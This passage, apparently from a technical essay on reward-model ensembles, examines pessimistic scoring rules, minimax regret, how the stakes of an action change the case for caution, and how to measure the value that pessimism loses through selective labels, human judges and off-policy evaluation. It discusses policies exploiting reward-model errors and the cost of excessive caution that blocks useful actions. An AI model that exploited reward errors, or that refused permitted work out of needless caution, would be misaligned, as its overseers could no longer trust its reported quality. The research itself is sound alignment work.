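The essay has the highest worst-case value, and the dialogue has the smallest maximum regret. Minimax regret is still cautious. If the dialogue were worth −1.0 to a user it did not suit, its maximum regret would be 2.0 and the rule would pick the essay. With two answers and two cases, the rule always makes the same choice as someone who considers the cases equally likely.

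A trained policy can do better by mixing the two answers. If it writes dialogues 71% of the time, its expected regret is 0.29 in both cases, which is lower than the worst-case regret of either answer alone.

In an ensemble, each model's regret for an answer is the highest score it gives any candidate minus its score for that answer. Regret depends only on score differences, so a model's zero point again has no effect. For answers A and B from the first table of scores, the largest regrets are 1.1 and 0.7, so B wins under this criterion, as it does under the minimum rule. But if A's lowest score were 0.7 instead of 0.2, its largest regret would be 0.6 and A would win, while the minimum rule would still pick B.

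However, minimax regret depends on which other answers are available. For example, the options could also include a list worth 0 if dialogues suit the user and 2.5 if they don't. The largest regrets would then be 1.5 for the essay, 1.9 for the dialogue and 2.0 for the list, so the rule would switch from the dialogue to the essay. Similarly, in best-of-N, one more draw could reverse the choice between two earlier candidates. The rule also gives an implausible case as much weight as a likely one, so a single badly wrong reward model can still decide the outcome.

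### Adjusting pessimism during use

A system could learn from results how pessimistic to be. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with two value estimates for each action. Before each episode, their method, TOP, chose whether to use the average of the two or a lower bound. It then made that choice more likely if the robot received more reward than in the previous episode, and less likely if it received less.

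Plain averaging did better than the lower bound on a running task called HalfCheetah but worse on a hopping task. TOP matched the better option on both. On HalfCheetah it scored about 13,100, compared with about 11,200 for a fixed pessimistic rule that used the same kind of value estimates. The best choice also changed during training. On a four-legged robot, TOP became more pessimistic for about half the run and then less so. Pessimism also discourages exploration in these tasks, so these results do not show how much the best λ varies when a system only picks from a list of answers.

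TOP chooses its level of pessimism from values that the researchers set in advance. According to *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it can handle only a few values because it gets one piece of feedback per episode. In that paper's tests, this kind of selection failed to find the moderate pessimism that helps on two walking tasks.

In *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) delay choosing how pessimistic to be until the system is in use. They train one network to estimate a lower bound on each action's value for every δ. The system then keeps a running estimate of which δ best fits what it observes. For example, the bounds might imply 3 points over the next few moves for δ = 0.05 and 5 points for δ = 0.5. If the system earns 5, it shifts toward δ = 0.5 and becomes less pessimistic.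 Hong and colleagues report better results than existing conservative methods on several benchmarks, including Atari games.

This correction relies on actions the system takes. If a system is too pessimistic to write dialogues, it can infer that it underrates them only from finding that it underrates the essays it does write, and the two errors may be unrelated.

Language models also get less feedback than robots, which receive rewards throughout an episode. A chatbot may get one rating per conversation, if any. Suppose a company gives each user one of two values of λ, the true reward varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the average true reward differs by 0.015 between the two settings. The company would need about 3,200 rated conversations per setting for that difference to equal two standard errors. If users give higher ratings to flattery, λ will drift toward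 whatever value pleases them most. The method of Hsu and colleagues needs no feedback, but it can misclassify a rare exploit as a rare success.

### The stakes

The right amount of pessimism also depends on how harmful an error would be. Suppose an action gains 0.5 with probability 0.99 and loses L otherwise. Its expected gain is 0.495 − 0.01L, so it is worth taking on average if L is below 49.5.

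| Action | L | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a paragraph that the user can delete | 0.5 | +0.49 |
| Changing code that takes a day to repair | 20 | +0.30 |
| Permanently deleting a customer's records | 1,000 | −9.51 |

The probability of failure is the same in all three cases, but refusal is warranted only in the third. The same λ therefore can't be right for both drafting text and irreversible actions, unless the scores already reflect L.

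Scores learned from preferences may not reflect how much worse a disaster is than an ordinary mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 5 points below its rival wins 0.7% of comparisons, and one that scores 50 points below wins practically none. Raters would reject both almost every time, so their choices contain little information about how much worse the second answer is.

Disagreement within an ensemble is no substitute for an estimate of L. If each of five models has an independent 1% chance of recognizing the possible loss, all five miss it 95% of the time. They then all score the action at 0.5, and no aggregation rule will penalize it, however large L is. A variance penalty based on the true probabilities is too cautious. With λ = 0.5, it rejects the action once L exceeds about 8.6, although the action is worth taking up to L = 49.5. Estimating L separately for each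 type of action is safer than relying on λ to account for it.

High stakes also require much better evidence. With L = 1,000, the chance of failure must be below about one in 2,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 tests without a failure.

### Pessimism beyond expected value

Maximizing expected value already leads to caution when losses are large, so further pessimism needs a separate justification. One is that the estimated probabilities may be wrong. At L = 30, the action above has an expected gain of about 0.20, but if the true chance of failure is 3% instead of 1%, it has an expected loss of about 0.42. A developer who considers 1% and 3% equally likely can use 2%, which gives an expected loss of 0.11 and rules out the action without extra pessimism. The case for pessimism is stronger when the developer cannot put odds on the possible errors, or when optimization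 selects the actions whose risks the model underestimates.

Another reason for pessimism is the risk of ruin, a loss that ends all future gains. A system that takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has a 37% chance of surviving. The loss, L, must include everything the system would have earned later. If it would have taken 1,000 more safe actions worth 0.5 each, L is at least 500, about ten times the break-even point. Someone might go further and cap the chance of ruin regardless of the expected gain, for instance because the people who would suffer the loss are not those who would benefit.

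Too much pessimism, though, can rule out every useful act. Almost any email, code change or piece of medical advice could do serious harm in some conceivable case. If every option has an equally bad worst case, a rule that compares worst cases cannot distinguish between them. If the developer treats doing nothing as safe, the rule always selects it, even when a delayed repair or a missing warning would also do harm. ATAC considers only cases that fit the data. This helps with familiar actions, but the data rule out very little about actions they do not contain. A strict cap on risk has a similar effect. A developer who requires a failure rate below one in 2,000 but can run only 1,000 tests will never have enough evidence to approve even a perfectly safe action.

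Changing the action is often better than increasing the discount. Suppose the system asks a person before deleting the records, which reduces the gain by 0.05, and the person stops 99% of the deletions that would go wrong. With L = 1,000, the expected gain becomes 0.495 − 0.05 − 0.10, or about 0.35. A higher λ would only block the deletion, for a gain of zero.

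## Can the lost value be measured?

Records from a pessimistic rule contain little information about how much value the rule lost. In the earlier example of options A and B, a rule that never tries B loses 0.3 successes per round if B succeeds 90% of the time, and nothing if B succeeds 10% of the time. A's results are equally likely in both cases, so even 1,000 rounds of A provide no evidence about which case is true. To measure the loss, a developer needs the true reward of answers that the rule rejected.

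### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts and banks have the same difficulty. A court must release a defendant to learn whether they would return for a hearing, and a bank must make a loan to learn whether the applicant would repay it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this difficulty its name. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, so a decision rule can look excellent on them while rejecting many good cases.

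*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the one-sided evidence D'Amour had when he worked on small loans. Repayment records showed whether an AI system was right to refuse a loan that the loan officers had approved, but there was no record to check when the system would have approved a loan that they refused. An AI agent that acts only when its pessimistic score is positive has the same problem. The actions that λ = 0.1 allows and λ = 0.5 blocks appear only in records kept at λ = 0.1.

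The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. As D'Amour points out, a lender directly loses money when borrowers default, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant. Similarly, a developer hears complaints about bad answers, but not about good answers that users never saw.

Without further assumptions, the records can only narrow the lost value to a range. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) that the width of this range is proportional to the share of cases that the new system would accept and the current one rejected. The same reasoning applies to the 100-prompt example, where the pessimistic pick and the pick by average score differ on 40 prompts. Suppose users saw only the pessimistic picks, which were worth 0.7 each on those 40 prompts. If true rewards run from 0 to 1, the unseen answers could be worth anything in that range, so the net effect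 of pessimism could be anywhere from −0.12 to +0.28. The actual figure in the example is +0.055.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact values by adding two assumptions. Acceptance must be unrelated to the outcome given the recorded information, and every kind of case must have some chance of acceptance. Human judges can break the first assumption by acting on unrecorded information. A scoring rule meets the first assumption because it uses only recorded scores, but it breaks the second because it always returns the answer with the highest score.

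Another approach, which lenders call reject inference, is to predict the outcomes of rejected cases from those of accepted ones. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik (2004) found that this works only under narrow conditions. It looks even less promising for unfamiliar answers, because the reward models are already bad at estimating the quality of dialogues from data about essays.

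*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* instead follows up on decisions that a trading algorithm rejected. Such follow-up is much easier with text than with loans, because a developer can run both scoring rules on the same candidates, keep the rejected answer, and have someone judge it without sending it to a user.

### Gold models and answer keys

Judging answers with a gold reward model takes the fewest resources. For best-of-N, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the proxies and the gold model, which took about 700 GPU hours. Those scores are enough to calculate D, the difference in true reward between the two picks, for every prompt. The researchers compared gold scores prompt by prompt, but they compared each ensemble with single proxies, not with the average of the same ensemble. Anyone who kept the scores could calculate the gross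 loss without generating more answers, though the result would still depend on the gold model's biases.

With an answer key, D can only be 1, 0 or −1. The gross loss is then the share of questions that the average score gets right and the pessimistic score gets wrong. A developer has to count these questions, because the two accuracy figures alone leave a wide range of possible losses, as they did for the caution method of Yu and colleagues. But an answer key doesn't measure whether an explanation is clearer or a method more elegant, and most requests to a chatbot have no answer key.

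### Labeling the disagreements

Human judges can fill some of this gap at a reasonable cost, because they only need to look at prompts where the two rules disagree:

1. Take a random sample of prompts from real use.
2. Draw one list of candidates for each prompt, score the list with the ensemble, and record the pick by average score and the pessimistic pick.
3. Set D to zero where the picks are the same, and note the share of prompts where they differ.
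4. Show judges both picks for a random sample of the remaining prompts. Shuffle the order, and don't tell the judges which rule chose which answer.
5. Ask which answer is better and by how much.
6. Average the losses and the gains over the judged prompts, and multiply both by the share from step 3.

In the 100-prompt example, pessimism is worse on 15 of the 40 disagreements, or 37.5%. With 400 judged disagreements, the standard error of that share is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 400), or 2.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.7 points either way. Halving the interval takes 1,600 judgments. If the rules differ on 40% of prompts, the developer needs about 1,000 prompts to find 400 disagreements. If they differ on only 5%, the developer needs 8,000, which adds computing time but no human labor.

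The gross loss also depends on the size of each loss. Suppose the losses average 0.3, as in the example, but vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gross loss estimated from those 1,000 prompts would then be 0.045, give or take 0.01. A developer who asks only which answer is better can't estimate the gross loss, because that question doesn't distinguish trivial losses from serious ones.

These intervals cover only sampling error, but the judges also make mistakes. Coste and colleagues say human annotators usually agree 60% to 75% of the time. Two independent judges who are each right 75% of the time agree 62.5% of the time, which is within that range. With one such judge per prompt, a true share of 37.5% would be measured as about 43.8%, because random mistakes move the measured share toward one half. The developer can correct for this if they know the judges' accuracy, but the correction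 doubles the width of the interval, to nearly 10 points either way.

Noisy ratings distort the gross loss more than the net effect. Random errors cancel in an average of D, but not in an average of losses, which counts every rating in favor of pessimism as zero. Suppose the two picks were always equally good, but the measured difference had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judged disagreements would show an average loss of 0.20 and an equal average gain. Because the picks differ on 40% of prompts, the apparent gross loss would be 0.08, when the true figure is zero.

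More judges per answer would reduce this error. A developer can also bound it by splitting the judges into two groups. The first group identifies the prompts where pessimism was worse, and the second group's ratings are used to estimate how much worse. If the groups' errors are independent and average to zero, this estimate is on average no higher than the true gross loss, because the first group will miss some losses and wrongly include some gains. Using the same ratings for both steps gives an estimate that is on average no lower than the true gross loss, so the true value should lie between the two estimates, apart from sampling error.

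### Judges who prefer the familiar

More judges will not help if they all undervalue unfamiliar answers, as the evidence on typicality bias suggests that human raters do. Suppose the average score picks the less familiar answer on all 40 disagreements, and the judges rate each of those answers too low by the same amount:

| Judges' bias against the unfamiliar answer | Avoided harm | Gross loss | Net effect |
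|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.045 | +0.055 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.030 | +0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.015 | +0.135 |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.000 | +0.175 |

A bias of 0.3 makes the loss vanish from the results and more than triples the apparent benefit of pessimism.

AI judges may well have the same bias. In plots of individual math answers, Yu and colleagues found low rewards for some answers that followed the required format but not the style the reward model favored. They conclude that reward models mostly measure how closely an answer fits a learned style. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few questions and one small reward model. Still, any judge trained on human preferences could have learned the raters' taste.

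Developers could test their judges on problems with known answers. They would collect correct solutions, some using common methods and some using rare ones, and have the judges rate them without the answer key. If the rare solutions get lower ratings, the gap is an estimate of the judges' bias against rare methods. This estimate may be too high, because an unusual solution can be harder to follow.

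Keeping judged results separate from verified ones also helps. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this when predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It evaluates predictions by standard methods where the outcome is certain, and elsewhere uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect. A developer could likewise report the gross loss on checkable prompts separately from the gross loss estimated by judges.

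### Reusing one pool of answers

The cost of pessimism in best-of-N depends on N, but measuring it doesn't require new answers for every N. Coste and colleagues use an estimator, which they credit to Nakano and colleagues (2021), that gets the result for every N from one pool. Let P be the number of answers in the pool, and rank them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. In a random subset of N answers, the answer ranked i wins if it is in the subset and the other N − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight is therefore

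weight of rank i = (i − 1 choose N − 1) / (P choose N)

The estimate is the sum of each answer's true reward times its weight. Suppose a pool has four answers, whose true rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 in order of rising proxy score:

| N | Weights, lowest to highest rank | Estimated true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.60 |
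| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 |

A single pool of four answers is enough to show the rise and fall in true performance that comes with overoptimization. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many pools, but they get noisier as N approaches P. At N = P there is only one subset, so the estimate depends on a single answer per prompt.

Ranking the pool once by average score and once by pessimistic score gives the mean true reward of each rule, and so the net effect. Gross loss needs both picks from the same subset. Take an answer i that ranks above j by average score but below it by pessimistic score. Let B be the number of answers that rank below i by average score and also below j by pessimistic score. The chance that a random subset leads the average to pick i and the pessimistic rule to pick j is

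(B choose N − 2) / (P choose N)

Multiplying this by the loss, r*(i) − r*(j), for each pair where the loss is positive, and summing the results, gives an unbiased estimate of the gross loss. This requires true rewards for the whole pool, which is practical with a gold model or an answer key. With human judges, the developer can leave most low-ranked answers unscored, since they are almost never selected. In a pool of 1,000 answers with N = 100, the selected answer is among the 50 highest-ranked more than 99% of the time.

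### Making the comparison fair

Two rules with the same N have the same KL divergence from the reference policy under the standard best-of-N formula, which depends only on N. Policies trained with the same β may differ in KL divergence, so one may avoid exploits simply because it has changed less. Comparing trained policies at equal KL divergence shows which score produces the better policy.

The method of estimating the divergence matters too. For PPO, Coste and colleagues use half the average squared log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, because the plain average of the log ratio is noisy and can be negative. The two methods give similar results only when the policies are close. If every answer had a log ratio of 10, the true divergence would be 10 and their estimate would be 50. When comparing two policies, a developer should therefore use the same estimator for both, and shouldn't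 compare these PPO estimates with values from the best-of-N formula.

A developer choosing between methods needs to compare each at its own best setting rather than at equal divergence, because the best amount of divergence may differ between them. Coste and colleagues made their main PPO comparison this way. With noisy labels, if they had given averaging the same KL weight as the pessimistic rules, poor tuning would have made averaging look worse than it is.

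Researchers should choose the best setting using a separate set of prompts. Yu and colleagues report the highest accuracy over ten values of N, from 1 to 512, and the highest of ten noisy results is likely to be partly luck. This bias affects every method, but it favors those with more settings to choose from, such as a pessimistic rule, which has both λ and N to tune.

### Answers a trained policy no longer writes

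Labeling disagreements between the average and pessimistic scores captures only part of the loss in a trained policy. In the essay and dialogue example with a KL penalty, pessimism reduced the share of dialogues from 82% to 3.5%. At that share, 57% of 16-answer lists from the pessimistic policy contain no dialogue. If training had reduced the share to 0.1%, 98% of the lists would contain none. The two scores might then agree on nearly every list, and the measured loss would be close to zero because so few lists would include the dialogues that pessimism had made rare.

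*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example of how misleading such records can be. Every model in a certain range accepts only one type of case, and all the accepted cases turn out well, so the record is perfect no matter what happened to the rejected cases.

The developer can fill the gap by training a second, less pessimistic policy on the average scores, sampling new answers from both policies, and having judges compare them. One answer from each policy per prompt is not enough to measure gross loss, because even identical policies would produce many pairs in which one answer is better. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this problem. The method requires at least one more training run, and with only one run per policy, part of the difference may be due to chance in training.

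Sampling from the reference policy takes less work. In the example, it writes 3 dialogues for every 100 essays, so 100 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one dialogue. Choosing the samples with the highest average score across the proxies can find good answers that the pessimistic policy no longer gives, although it doesn't show exactly how well a policy trained on the average would have done.

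### Letting some rejected answers through

Some outcomes are visible only after a user receives the answer, such as whether code still works a month later. To measure these, a developer can occasionally send the answer that pessimism rejected. Suppose the system gets 100,000 prompts, pessimism and averaging pick different answers on 40,000 of them, and 2% of those users, chosen at random, get the answer with the highest average score. If true reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the developer could use the 800 results to estimate pessimism's net effect per prompt to within about 0.008 at 95% confidence. If pessimism helps as much as in the 100-prompt example, the experiment would lower true reward by only about 0.001 per prompt.

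*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes randomizing the screening method as the ideal way to compare human recruiters, a conventional algorithm, and an algorithm that explores unfamiliar candidates. Its data came from past records, which showed applicants' quality only if the firm had interviewed them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates this kind of problem to bandits, where learning about an option requires choosing it. Random acceptance is a reasonable risk for drafts a user can discard, but not for actions such as deleting a customer's records.

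The experiment measures the net effect but not the gross loss, because no user receives both answers. Grouping the prompts by type gives a lower limit on the gross loss. Suppose ten of the 40 disagreements in every 100 prompts are requests for film scripts, and the answer with the higher average score is better on those ten by an average of 0.16. The gross loss is then at least 10 × 0.16 / 100 = 0.016 per prompt. The developer can recover that amount right away by turning pessimism off for film scripts.

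Instead of showing rejected answers at random, a developer could use a milder rule for half the users. D'Amour explains that a trial of a strict and a permissive system narrows the possible range of performance for a third system that nobody has used. In his loan example, some uncertainty remains because nobody knows how the strict officers would have decided the permissive officers' cases. Scoring rules don't have this problem, since a developer can run them again on any stored list of answers. If plain averaging picks a different answer from λ = 0.5 on 40% of prompts, but differs from both λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 on only 15%, then testing both values reduces the width of the range for averaging from 0.40 to 0.15, apart from sampling error.

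### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from answers that an old policy gave. It gives more weight to answers that the new policy would produce more often:

estimated reward of new policy = average, over the old policy's answers, of [π_new(y) / π_old(y)] · r*(y)

The estimate is unbiased if the old policy had some chance of giving every answer the new one might give. Its precision depends on the new policy's coverage coefficient C, now measured against the old policy. If true rewards run from 0 to 1, the standard error with n recorded answers is at most √(C/n), so the records may give only about as much precision as n/C fresh answers.

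Suppose a developer wants to estimate how the policy that writes 82% dialogues would perform, using 10,000 answers from the one that writes 3.5%. If the two policies differ only in how often they write dialogues, and not in which dialogues or essays they write, C is about 19 and the records are as informative as roughly 520 fresh answers from the new policy. If the old policy wrote dialogues only 0.1% of the time, they are as informative as about 15. If it never wrote one, the formula gives the missing dialogues a value of zero, and the result shows no sign of the error.

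Real policies also differ in wording, which can make C very large. C is at least exp(KL), so two policies with a KL divergence of 10 have a C above 22,000, and even 10,000 records could provide less information than a single fresh answer. Off-policy evaluation is better suited to choices from a short list, where the system picked each candidate with a known probability. If the developer let rejected answers through 2% of the time, each of them gets a weight of 50, which is manageable. This limit on off-policy evaluation would remain even if every recorded reward were correct, unlike the lower bound on regret that Huang and colleagues prove.

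### Studies that measured the loss

No published study seems to report the gross loss for a reward model ensemble. The closest direct measurement is in *Depth or Description?* (2026), which deals with policies for deciding what information to gather. It compares three ways of choosing among candidate policies:

- The greedy rule takes the policy with the highest estimated value.
- The pessimistic rule first subtracts an error bound from each estimate.
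- Validation selection tries every candidate on separate data and takes the one that does best.

When the policies faced the same kind of data they were fitted to, the greedy rule chose the best candidate in 107 of 108 settings. Pessimism lost 0.25 (interval 0.15 to 0.34) in the comparison with the least data, and 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) with eight times as much. The error bound grew with the size of a policy's decision tree, so pessimism favored simpler policies. These figures are close to the gross loss from pessimism, because the greedy rule left almost no harm for it to prevent.

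Pessimism did better when the data changed, cutting regret from 0.029 to 0.016, although the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In two other tests, the greedy rule picked policies that scored 14.0% and 16.2%, when the best available scored 54.1% and 39.2%. Pessimism with exact error bounds raised the results to 54.1% and 30.6%. But a developer wouldn't have exact bounds, and those calculated from 111 validation examples were between 6.0 and 7.2, too large to help choose a policy when the scale only runs from 0 to 1.

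Validation selection was never worse than either rule. Its regret was at most 0.003 in the main experiments, and it came within 2.8 points of the best available policy in the other two tests. It used the same validation examples that the pessimistic rule used to calculate its bounds, so the examples were more useful for testing the candidates than for deciding how much to subtract. A developer with 400 judged disagreements could use them to choose directly between plain averaging and several values of λ. The judges' biases would carry over into that choice, and it would be reliable only for prompts like those the judges had seen.
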